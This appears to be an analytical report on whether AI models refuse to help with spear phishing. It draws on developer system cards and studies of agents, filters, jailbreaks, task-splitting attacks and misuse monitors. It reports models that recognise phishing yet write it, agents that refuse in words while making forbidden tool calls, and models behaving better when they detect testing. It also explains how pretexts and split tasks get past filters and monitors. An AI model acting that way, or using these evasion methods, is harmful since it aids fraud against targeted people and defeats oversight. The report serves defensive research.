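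One of the multi-turn suites is a useful template for a phishing test. It covers influence operations (campaigns that use deception to sway public opinion) in sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each. The simulated users reveal their deceptive purpose gradually, and many of their requests look like ordinary work, such as editing copy or organising data. Partial help towards the harmful goal counts as a failure.

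In these conversations the model helped with legitimate messaging for a social media campaign but refused to produce the coordinated posting schedule and invented account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent people. It could help with one and refuse the other because the deceptive work was separate from the messaging. A spear-phishing email may not allow this separation, since the friendly message is itself the deception.

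### OpenAI's hard cases

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, uses a different kind of test set, called Production Benchmarks. OpenAI built it because its earlier standard tests had become too easy to show much difference between models. It consists of conversations that represent difficult examples in real use, with a focus on cases where OpenAI's existing models did not yet respond well. The main measure is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which neither the reply nor any action breaks OpenAI's safety policies. Like Anthropic, OpenAI ran the tests without system-level safeguards.

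GPT-6 Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety evaluation. It was less prone to unnecessary or judgmental warnings. It also handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones, which is encouraging for its responses to phishing requests.

OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. As a hypothetical example, suppose an old model fails on one request in a thousand and the developer collects those failures as a test. A new model that handles 80% of them safely, and makes no new kinds of mistake, would fail on one ordinary request in five thousand. Its 80% score would look much worse than Anthropic's 94.67%, but the two would not be comparable because the 80% would cover only requests that the old model had failed on.

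Tests built from known failures are likely to under-represent phishing requests whose pretexts fooled the model, even though the conversations come from real use. A conversation can be included only if a person or an automated system recognised that it went wrong. A model that wrote a convincing email for a supposed sales campaign may have helped a fraudster without any sign of it in the conversation. Expert-written tests like Anthropic's can include such cases deliberately, but they depend on the experts' guesses about how fraudsters behave.

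OpenAI also tests jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Its fixed set covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models wrote the prompts, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Astra's high refusal rates are therefore some evidence that it also resists unfamiliar attackers, but weaker evidence that it resists jailbreaks on subjects outside the set, such as fraud. In another OpenAI test, attackers adapt over several turns and try repeatedly.

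### Agents and fraud

In its agent tests, OpenAI found that Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when asked to carry out harmful tasks such as committing fraud. These tests again draw on difficult production examples, and include ChatGPT conversations in which connected services let the model take actions.

However, fraud includes many things besides phishing, such as false refund claims and purchases with stolen cards. An agent might get much better at refusing those without getting better at refusing to research a finance manager and write her a phishing email. The finding is also relative, and a model that is safer than its predecessor can still help many fraudsters.

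Anthropic's agent tests cover malicious use of Claude Code (its programming tool), malicious use of a computer, and influence campaigns. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that, as an agent without the additional production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models tested. It also helped most often with harmless security tasks and with those useful to both attackers and defenders. Both results probably arise because a model that is more willing to help with security work will also help more of the people who misuse it.

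In single-turn chat, Opus 5.5's harmless response rate was only slightly below Opus 5's. The chat figure alone would not have shown the change in the model's behavior as an agent. This is a reason for caution when using chat results to judge spear phishing, because researching the target and sending the message are both tasks for an agent.

### Tests that change with each release

The developers revise their tests often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, introduced harder assessments of the model's safeguards. Anthropic updated its tracking and surveillance tests for Sonnet 5 to keep up with new threats, and it added a set of long conversations about elections for Opus 5. The influence operations suite for Fable 5.1 replaced an older one.

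Developers change their tests because a test that every model passes is no longer useful, and because attackers change their methods too. A lower score from one card to the next can therefore mean a harder test instead of a weaker model. Both companies rerun the tests on older models and report those results alongside the new model's, so comparing models within one card is much safer than comparing them between cards.

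The range of tests also varies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra, has a section on safe completions by agents, but *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from the same month, lists no such section. This would leave a gap for anyone tracking how OpenAI's agents respond to fraud.

Both companies have since released stronger models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI published its card for GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. These models' refusal rates may differ from their predecessors'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, reports that OpenAI changed the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks.

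A test in another field shows how much refusals can change during development. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether pre-release versions of GPT-6.2 Astra would help users evade the screening of biological orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the biological filters switched off rarely refused. GPT-6 Astra had not shown this weakness under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so the filters would have compensated for the model's weakness.

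If a model fails to refuse as it was trained to, developers may have fewer other safeguards against phishing than against some other harms. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the safeguards that distinguish Fable from Mythos are for cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses dangerous capabilities in three categories, which do not include fraud: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Both companies have other filters and monitor accounts for fraud, but they test most intensively for harms that could be catastrophic.

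The same priorities affect who gets to test before release. Anthropic brought in several outside companies to test Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker on 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two. A phishing test of that size, with and without pretexts, would settle much of what can't be determined from the general averages.

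### Private prompts and self-chosen grading

Developers have reason to keep most of their test prompts private, because published prompts can end up in training data and make later scores meaningless, and attackers could use some as instructions. But outsiders then cannot see how many prompts concern phishing, whether any name a target, or how convincing the pretexts are. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish a separate rate for phishing, and the number of prompts it is based on, without releasing the prompts themselves.

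The companies also choose what counts as a failure, which lets them make their models look better, but the 2026 cards include several unflattering results. Anthropic reported that its newest model had the lowest harmless response rate in the table, and that Opus 5.5 was the least likely to refuse as a malicious agent. It also graded the drug replies more strictly than many outsiders would have. Companies can still make honest mistakes. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test because it had set up the earlier run incorrectly. Outsiders would have trouble finding a similar error in a private test of fraud.

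A model may also behave better when it detects signs that it is being tested. OpenAI lists this awareness as a limitation of its alignment results, which concern the model's own conduct more than its answers to harmful requests. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. If this also affects responses to requests for phishing emails, models will refuse more often in tests before release than in ordinary use. OpenAI's tests, which are built from real conversations, should be harder for a model to recognise than Anthropic's, in which another model plays the user.

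## Requests to research a named person

Spear phishing is more convincing than ordinary phishing because the attacker has researched the target and can mention, for example, a conference where they spoke last month. Models appear to refuse this research much less often than they refuse to write the email. A refusal at the research stage would be valuable because the attacker would not yet have these details.

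### A research agent that never refused

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), built a tool that researched people, then wrote and sent them phishing emails. They recruited 101 volunteers, mostly around universities, who expected targeted marketing emails. For the research, they connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to Google's search service and a simple text browser. The agent searched for the person and read what it found until it had enough, usually after two to five sources. It then wrote a profile that ideally covered the person's latest projects, interests and collaborators.

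Most models refused when the researchers asked openly for a phishing email, but the models never refused to do the research.

The agent profiled the 51 volunteers who were due to receive AI-written emails. The researchers judged 88% of the profiles accurate and sufficient. Another 8% were about the right person but had little useful information, and 4% described the wrong person. If these percentages cover all 51 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 88% figure is roughly 77% to 95%. The emails based on the profiles got about as many clicks as emails written by human experts.

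The agent had an easier job than some attackers would. It started from the affiliation and field that volunteers gave when they signed up, which made it easy to find the right person even when the name was common. People at universities also tend to have web pages about their work. An attacker targeting a charity's finance manager would also know her employer, so the test is fairly realistic for targets at work. It is less informative about private people with a common name and no public job.

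All of these models date from 2024, and their developers have since released many newer ones. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o did not refuse this kind of research, but current models may behave differently.

### Research with and without web tools

Heiding and colleagues suggest that the models complied because they were working as agents, where safety training tends to be less effective. If so, the same model should refuse the same request more often in an ordinary chat. The researchers did not report that comparison, but an experiment on models from the same year tested something similar.

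In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the contact details of computer science professors at ten leading universities. They tested each model without web access, with a search tool, and with a browser that could also open pages and follow links. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused with and without the tools, and warned that sharing such details could lead to harassment. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in both cases. Without web access, they answered from memory and were often wrong. Claude gave 1,384 names, of which 795 were correct. With full browsing, GPT-4o correctly named 570 professors and found email addresses for 95.9% of them and phone numbers for 71.4%. The scoring of contact details was generous, because the researchers asked five times and counted a success if any answer was right.

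Web access made GPT-4o and Claude much better at researching a named person, but it doesn't seem to have changed their willingness to do so. It did make them more willing to write suspicious emails. Without it, all three models refused to write an email asking the recipient for login details or money, but with it, GPT-4o and Claude wrote such emails in most of the set-ups that Kim and colleagues tried.

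These results suggest that giving a model tools makes it less likely to refuse requests that it would refuse in chat. But GPT-4o didn't refuse even in chat when asked for a professor's phone number, so the agent setting is probably not the main reason that Heiding and colleagues encountered no refusals. A simpler explanation is that a request to research someone's work looks harmless in any setting.

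Gemini's refusals show that a developer can train a model to refuse requests to research a named person. But Gemini still wrote personalised phishing emails when Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues supplied Instagram posts themselves.

### The gap between chat and agents

Later tests strongly support the general claim that models refuse less often when they act as agents, though that claim explains little about research on named people. Many of these tests use AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks that come with the tools needed to carry them out. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains that AgentHarm gives each run a harm score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent completed the task. It also records a refusal if the agent declines at any point, even after several tool calls.

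In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) sent the same AgentHarm requests to eight open-weight models in several settings. They began with plain chat, then added instructions written for an agent, then showed the model the tools but asked it to reply in words, and finally told it to use the tool.

| Model | Refusals in chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible | Told to use the tool |
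|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

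Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference. Refusals fell in all eight models once the tools were visible, and fell further when the researchers told the model to use them. Larger size did not prevent this, since Qwen3-32B lost more of its refusals than Qwen3-8B. The researchers graded chat replies with another model but graded tool use by looking for the harmful tool calls, so the columns are not exactly comparable, but this difference in grading is far too small to explain the largest gaps.

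Rodríguez and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. When a model had tools, this activity still contained information about whether a request was harmful, but the request had to register as much more harmful before the model refused. A model with tools might therefore still refuse openly malicious requests but comply with a borderline one that it might refuse in chat, such as a request for a stranger's home address and daily routine.

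*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this in settings closer to personal data. The harmful requests concerned finance, healthcare, education and law, and the forbidden actions included querying a database for protected personal information. When given tools, five open-weight models each made an unsafe tool call on between 10% and 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. Safety reminders in the system prompt helped some models much more than others, cutting the rate of unsafe tool calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

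Stronger hosted models have a similar problem. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, with tools that gave access to records such as those of drug-trial patients. All six sometimes refused in words while requesting the forbidden data through the tools. Even when the system prompt stressed safety, this happened 219 times in about 4,500 attempted attacks.

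Agents refuse many openly harmful tasks. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reports that GPT-5, working as an agent, refused between 76% and 91% of them, depending on the set-up. It also refused 8% to 18% of harmless tasks, and this rate was higher in the set-ups where it refused harmful tasks more often.

These experiments, though, started with requests that a model ought to refuse, such as requests for confidential patient records. They can't show how often it would refuse to summarise a finance manager's career from public sources such as a conference programme. Even if agents refused everything that the same model refuses in chat, a GPT-4o agent would not refuse to look up a professor, because GPT-4o did not refuse that in chat.

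### Tests of tracking and surveillance

The closest thing to a test of researching people in Anthropic's system cards is a set of long test conversations about tracking and surveillance. Anthropic revised the set for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, so scores from before the revision are not comparable with later ones.

In one of these conversations, Sonnet 5 built a profiling taxonomy (a set of categories for sorting people) at the user's request, but declined to sort social media posts into the categories. Anthropic's reviewers took this as a sign that Sonnet 5 separated a conceptual framework from its real-world use more clearly than Sonnet 4.6 did.

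Stopping there is sensible, since a list of categories harms nobody by itself and a sociologist might want one. But it protects people less than it seems to, because the user keeps the categories and a small open-weight model can easily sort posts into them. The distinction is also hard to apply to spear phishing, where the attacker needs no such list and asks about a real person from the start.

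Later results do not show steady progress. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in long conversations. In several subject areas, the failures occurred mostly when the user presented the request as a mock-up, fiction or role-play. In September, the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on tracking and surveillance when Anthropic tested it through the API with no system prompt. The claude.ai system prompt and the production safeguards reduced the difference.

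Anthropic also put the profiling of dissidents and activists into its newer tests of influence operations. In both sets, the simulated user has a goal that the model could recognise as abuse, such as following a person or silencing critics. A phisher who asks about a finance manager's duties and suppliers need not reveal such a goal. A high score on these tests would show that a model protects people from stalkers and hostile governments, but it would be weak evidence that the model refuses to research a phisher's target.

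### Public figures, private people and unknown names

Spear phishers often target ordinary employees, but models seem to have refused more often when the named person was famous. Kim and colleagues asked their three models to write social media posts recommending an investment in a real person's name. Without web access, Claude refused for six of ten well-known technology figures and Gemini for two, but both wrote the posts for all ten professors in a second group. GPT-4o wrote every post. With a search tool, Claude and Gemini wrote the posts for the technology figures too.

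GPT-4o and Claude were also more willing to write an email to an institutional address than to a Gmail address. An attacker trying to get into a company would target work addresses, though such an address may also suggest ordinary business. These groups were small and the models are old, so the exact rates matter less than the possibility that models refuse based on a person's fame or email provider rather than the likely harm.

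Sometimes the agent first has to work out who the person is. In their phishing test, Kim and colleagues gave the agent only an email address, and 60 volunteers then checked the emails written to them. The academics among them reported that at most 12.1% of the emails of any one type contained no correct information about them. For volunteers in other jobs, the figure reached 40.7%, even when the agent could search the web. The 88% accuracy that Heiding and colleagues found at universities would therefore probably be lower for the general public.

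A request can also begin with an account name. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) shows that models with web access can read a person's social media profile and infer facts such as demographic traits from it. This is a harder problem than looking up a named professional, because people may have chosen not to state those facts or to post without their real name. A complete ban on identifying anonymous account holders would hinder legitimate work, such as a reporter's investigation of an anonymous fraudster. But a developer could reasonably require a much better reason for such a request than for one from a tenant who wants to check a landlord and already has the name.

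### The case for allowing these searches

Most people who look someone up have a decent reason. A tenant wants to know whether a landlord owns the flat before paying a deposit, and someone meeting a stranger from a dating app wants to check that the person's name and job are real. Small firms check the directors of new suppliers, and reporters check who sits on a company's board. A model that refused all such requests would make some of these people less safe.

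The information is also public, so a refusal doesn't keep it from a determined attacker. Two members of Heiding's team gathered the same sort of profile by hand for four targets, taking an average of 23 minutes and 27 seconds per target. That extra time would matter little to an attacker with a single valuable target, but a refusal might do more harm to an honest user who can't search as well or can't pay a professional to do it.

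This argument is much weaker when the attacker has many targets. At the speed of Heiding's team, profiles of 1,000 people would take about 390 hours. Kim's agents collected contact details at an average of 9.1 seconds and 2.2 cents per person, so 1,000 people would take about two and a half hours and cost $22. Contact details are easier to collect than a full profile, so the comparison exaggerates the time saved. But even a profile and a finished email together cost only about four cents, according to Heiding and colleagues. The tedium of assembling public facts gave people some protection, and an agent removes most of it.

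Limiting research on named people can also prevent harms other than phishing. A violent former partner can make the same request as a tenant who is nervous about a landlord, and the person being looked up has no chance to object. Mistakes can also harm people even if they never use the model. If 4% of profiles describe the wrong person, about one in 25 checks on landlords could blame the landlord for a namesake's record.

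*Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* cites the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which sets strict requirements for automated profiling, including telling people about it and letting them object. The paper recommends restricting models' analysis of social media accounts to ethically approved uses. That may suit university research, but someone looking up a person before a date has no ethics board to approve the search. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, which seems a better starting point for deciding what a consumer chatbot should allow.

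### Looking someone up and compiling a file

The usage policies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI mostly use purpose, consent and the kind of information involved to distinguish looking a person up from compiling a file on them. None sets a number of facts at which a look-up becomes a file.

The profiles of people's work that Heiding and colleagues collected would be hard to catch under such rules. A model could correctly apply its developer's rules to everything it was told and still do all the research for an attack. GPT-4o's failure to refuse is therefore better evidence that such rules leave a gap in protection than that the model's training was faulty.

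A developer could have the model ask what the research is for. In conversations about cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 asks about the user's purpose earlier than Sonnet 4.6 did. The question may help a model identify an angry former partner who answers honestly, but a phisher can claim to be preparing for a sales call.

Limiting a model's tools avoids the need to judge the user's purpose. Kim and colleagues propose that models with web access should obey robots.txt files, which list the pages on a website that automated visitors should not open, and that websites should use these files to protect pages with personal details. In a consumer app, the provider runs the browser and can enforce this. The provider could not have enforced it in either experiment, because the researchers built their own browsing tools and used the model only to decide what to open. Many employers also want strangers to be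 able to find their staff, so they may choose not to restrict those pages.

Stricter refusals would also block some requests from honest users. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) compared several defences for agents and found that all of them made the agents refuse substantially more of AgentHarm's harmless tasks. Gupta and colleagues strengthened refusals by altering their models' internal activity, but the settings that nearly eliminated unsafe tool calls also suppressed harmless tool use or damaged the output.

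The number of people an account researches may be a better sign of phishing than the content of any single request, and account monitoring can detect it. A tenant looks up one landlord, whereas a phishing campaign may need hundreds of profiles. Recruiters and sales teams also research hundreds of people, so the provider would need to know enough about its business customers to distinguish them from phishers posing as such customers.

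## Split tasks, hidden intent and the filters that look for it

A provider that counts how many people an account has researched is compensating for how little a single request reveals. Heiding and colleagues say that only the sender's intentions separate a good phishing email from a legitimate one. If they are right, a model that receives only the text can't refuse phishing emails without also refusing legitimate ones, and stricter guardrails would mostly deprive honest users of help. Their experiment gives the claim some support, since slightly rewording the request got past most models' refusals, as pretexts did in the outside tests.

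### Signs of fraud in the email itself

The two emails also differ in whether their contents are true. Suppose the charity's finance manager gets a note giving new bank details for a supplier. Someone who could check the name and account number could tell whether the note was real without knowing the sender's motives.

A model asked to draft an email usually lacks the information to tell whether it is meant for fraud, but some requests reveal more than others. Signs of fraud include writing in a bank's name, linking to a web address that isn't the bank's, and asking the recipient to reply with a password. None of these is proof, since security trainers ask for such emails and marketing agencies often write in other companies' names. Still, a model can reasonably ask for more information before it helps to impersonate a bank than before it helps to invite someone to lunch.

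Tone gives weaker evidence. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues used language models to check emails for traits that make phishing work. They compared phishing emails written by five AI models with office emails from Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001. About 92% of the phishing emails manipulated the reader's emotions, compared with 7% of the office emails, and about 85% contained personal details, compared with 28%. Other traits were common in both sets. Of the office emails, 55% were persuasive and 56% asked for a specific action. Office email is also easier to distinguish from phishing than some other legitimate email. A charity writing to a past donor also tries to be emotional and personal, so a filter that relied on those traits would probably flag its email.

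Heiding and colleagues ran a detection test whose results count against a literal reading of their argument. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o how suspicious each of 381 emails was, 363 of which were phishing. Claude flagged all 301 phishing emails written by AI models and all nine written by human experts. It missed ten of the 53 ordinary phishing emails taken from existing collections, and flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails. When the researchers asked for its reasons, Claude often cited the sender's address and what the email said about the sender.

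The emails evidently contained signs of fraud, but not every model could detect them reliably. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the AI-written phishing emails that the researchers had sent to volunteers, and 11% of the legitimate ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two. Claude flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but with so small a sample its true rate of false alarms could still be about 15%.

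The sender's address matters a great deal here. The recipient's mail system has it, but the model that writes the email often doesn't, because the user can add the address and the real link later. Claude's result is therefore much better evidence for filtering incoming email than for filtering requests to write it. An agent that sends the email itself has more information, because it needs a sending account and the final link.

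### Recognising phishing and writing it anyway

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 101 of the emails that it later flagged. It had at least some of the information when it wrote them, but the question was different. The researchers first asked it for an email and later asked whether that email was suspicious.

*GuardPhish* measures the same gap in open-weight models. Its researchers assembled 70,015 requests, about half phishing and half legitimate, covering fake websites, emails, text messages and phone-call scripts. Five models classified every request as phishing or not. Eight models then received 800 phishing requests, 200 for each channel, and the researchers counted how often the reply was ready to use in an attack.

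Models recognised phishing intent up to 96% of the time and complied with up to 98.5% of requests for phone scripts, but the two figures come from different models. The 98.5% is for Vicuna 13B, which was not among the five models that classified the requests. It is fairer to compare recognition and compliance in the five models that did both tasks.

| Model | Phishing requests it failed to recognise | Legitimate requests it called phishing | Usable phishing emails | Usable phone scripts |
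|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9% | 26.0% | 4.0% | 19.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.0% | 5.4% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.0% | 5.8% | 79.5% | 87.5% |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.8% | 20.7% | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.1% | 6.4% | 85.5% | 77.5% |

A large gap remains between recognising phishing requests and refusing them. Mistral Small recognised about 99% of phishing requests, yet wrote a usable email for 85.5% of all phishing requests. A tendency to be suspicious of requests in general doesn't explain which models refused, either. Llama and Phi-3 both called more than a fifth of legitimate requests phishing, but Llama wrote few phishing emails and Phi-3 wrote more than any other model in the table.

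The recognition figures are somewhat inflated. The correct labels came mostly from a majority vote of the same five models, with human experts settling the 4% of requests on which the models disagreed. The models were also instructed to call a request phishing whenever they were unsure. Many of the requests state the fraud openly, and a request with a concealed purpose would be harder to recognise. That openness makes the compliance figures more troubling, because hidden intent can't explain why a model helped with a fraud that the request described.

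Because of this gap, an operator could stop more phishing requests by having the model classify each request before answering it. On these figures, Mistral Small would then stop about 99% of phishing requests and about 6% of legitimate ones. Many of the legitimate requests that models wrongly flagged were about defending against phishing, such as how to recognise a fake web address. The researchers had also matched the legitimate requests to the phishing ones in topic and structure, so the share of ordinary requests wrongly stopped would probably be lower.

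A small separate classifier can do the same job. The best of the five that the researchers trained on the data was right 98.27% of the time. But a fraudster who has downloaded a model can run it without either check. All eight models are several generations old, so newer open-weight models may refuse more often.

### What standard filters catch

Hosted services can run such a check on every request, but its usefulness depends on what the filter is designed to detect. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues tested three downloadable safety filters on 1,750 malicious requests, which they created by having GPT-4 write 50 variations of each of 35 requests for personalised phishing emails. GPT-4 itself produced a phishing email for 82% of the variations.

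| Filter | Default settings | With a written policy on spear phishing | With evidence required for each warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 0% | 92.7% | 82.5% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 12.1% | 84.3% | 69.0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 19.2% | 96.0% | 98.7% |

By default, the filters judged only whether a request was harmful, and they evidently classified most of these requests as harmless. The written policy listed four warning signs, including using someone's social media posts and imitating their style, and gave three examples. The filter was supposed to block any request that showed at least one sign. The last column shows the results when the filter had to check for each sign separately and give its evidence before deciding. This improved WildGuard's results slightly and made the other two filters worse.

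The improvement shows that general-purpose filters can miss a whole category of abuse until they are given a description of it. It is weaker evidence of how well the policy would work in use, because the researchers took the warning signs from the design of their own malicious requests and built every variation around at least two of the features the policy described. An attacker who worked differently would be harder to catch.

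The main results also include no false-alarm rate for the three filters, which is a serious omission because a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. A recruiter who asks for a friendly message based on a candidate's recent posts shows at least one of the warning signs, as does a salesperson who wants to match a client's tone.

The results by type of email fit the argument from intent quite well. With default settings, ShieldGemma caught 29.6% of requests for messages about invented threats, but only 5.2% of requests for natural-looking follow-ups to something the target had done. The policy raised these figures to 98.4% and 73.6%, but requests for messages that resembled normal correspondence were still the hardest to catch.

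Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues measured false alarms for a classifier they trained. In a test on 375 requests, it caught 168 of the 175 malicious ones and flagged none of the 200 legitimate ones, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%. More importantly, the legitimate requests were for ordinary office emails like those in the Enron collection, so the test did not measure how well the classifier separates malicious requests from legitimate requests for personalised emails to strangers.

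The age of the models that wrote the study's phishing emails matters less here, because the filters judged requests, not finished emails. But GPT-4 wrote the variations, and requests from people may be less uniform. A second classifier judged requests as they grew sentence by sentence, so it could intervene earlier. It caught 97% of the malicious fragments and wrongly flagged about 8% of the legitimate ones.

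Companies also decide which filter should cover phishing. Anthropic says the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 should block phishing that delivers malware, but that fraud and social engineering without malware are outside their scope. It says separate filters block some of the out-of-scope subjects, but doesn't say whether fraud is one of them. The cyber filters would therefore cover an email carrying an infected attachment, but not a note asking the finance manager to pay into a new account. The wording of the two could be almost the same, and the user need not mention the attachment.

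Anthropic classes researching people as "low-risk dual use", along with looking up systems and networks. It expects the filters to allow many of these requests but block a large fraction, as a precaution against missing something worse. That is stricter than what Heiding and colleagues encountered, since no model refused their research. But these filters look for cyberattacks, and a request about a finance manager's career may not look like a cyber request.

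### Harmless parts of a harmful task

In the cases covered so far, one request contained the user's whole purpose, even if the wording concealed it. In task splitting, the user pursues a harmful goal *h* through requests *q₁* to *qₖ*, none of which contains the whole purpose. The answers together are enough to achieve *h*, but no single answer is, and the user combines them where the provider can't see.

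*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why a better filter for single requests can't stop an attacker who splits a task into parts. Honest people ask for the same parts, and a filter that judges only the wording must treat the same request the same way, so it must either answer the attacker or refuse honest people too.

Simple arithmetic shows how bad the trade is. Suppose a filter blocks a share *p* of requests of this kind, whoever sends them, and the attacker needs all *k* parts and tries each once. If the decisions are independent, the chance of getting everything is

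*(1 − p)ᵏ*

If the attacker splits the task into seven parts and the filter blocks each part with probability *p* = 1%, the attacker succeeds about 93% of the time. To cut that to 50%, the filter would have to block about 9.4% of such requests, including the same share of those from honest users. Further attempts would raise the attacker's success rate again.

An attacker can also send the parts of a task to different models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an attacker with access to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that doesn't. Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful, so the attacker can give the difficult part to the capable model and the easy part to the weak one. In a test of writing programs with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus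 and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither managed more than about 3% alone. Jones and colleagues conclude that testing models one at a time, as developers mostly do, underestimates the risk.

They did not test phishing, and it fits their theory only in part. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measure what a capable model adds as

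*uplift = r(attack) − r(weak)*

where *r(attack)* is the attacker's success rate with the capable model's help and *r(weak)* is the rate with the weak model alone. For a difficult biology question, *r(weak)* is close to what guessing would achieve, so the uplift can be large. For a phishing email it is already high, since Vicuna wrote usable ones for 97.5% of requests in *GuardPhish*. Splitting the task to get a phishing email out of a hosted model would gain an attacker little that a downloaded model doesn't already offer.

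Commercial models probably still offer attackers some gain in email quality. In Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues' comparison, model judges rated the sender credible in 78% to 88% of emails from the three commercial models and 57% to 59% of emails from the two open-weight models. The larger gain may come from research, which agents do well and seldom refuse. If a hosted model profiles the finance manager and then refuses to write to her, it has already done the harder part of the work, and its refusal protects her only if the attacker can't get a passable email elsewhere.

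Brown and colleagues' own tests suggest that models resist some splitting. They used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refuse. GPT-5 gave the right answer to about 1% when asked directly, and splitting raised this to between 45% and 51%. Some of those right answers would be lucky guesses. GPT-5 also answered only 48% of the smaller questions, because many of them still looked dangerous enough to refuse. The parts of a phishing attack look much more innocent than these biology questions.

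### Monitors that read whole sequences

If no single request reveals the goal, a monitor has to consider several together. Brown and colleagues give the example of people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used a model at every stage of recruitment. Asking for a cover letter or help with interview questions is harmless on its own, so the provider could detect the fraud only by examining many requests from the same users.

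Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested how much earlier context helps a monitor detect misuse. They used 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless counterparts. A model played the agent and simulated its tools. With monitors set to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations, one that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful tasks, while one that also read everything before it caught 96%.

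This is good evidence that context across requests can reveal intent. The miss rate fell from 22% to about 4% with the same limit on false alarms. The conversations were artificial, though, and the researchers caution that good results on such a test don't show how a monitor would perform against someone trying to evade it.

Pramod and colleagues also checked when each monitor raised its first flag. They counted a flag as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the step that completed the goal. On harmful tasks, only 17% of first flags from the monitor that read everything were well timed, compared with 50% for the best monitor. Nearly all the badly timed flags were too early, often at a preparatory step that did no direct harm.

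For phishing, early flags may be less of a fault than this scoring implies. In one of the benchmark's conversations, an agent drafts a password-stealing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and completes the theft at message 68. The researchers want to credit a monitor for flags from message 25 onward. But in a chat product the draft is the harmful output, because the user can copy it and send it from anywhere, so a flag would be useful at message 14 and too late by message 25.

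The same monitors often raised an alarm when nothing harmful was going to happen. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. On most models, monitors designed to judge the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these. The researchers count these flags as errors because the model had already dealt with the request. An investigator looking for bad accounts might disagree. The attempt is still worth recording, because someone who has just been refused a fraudulent email is more likely than most users to try again.

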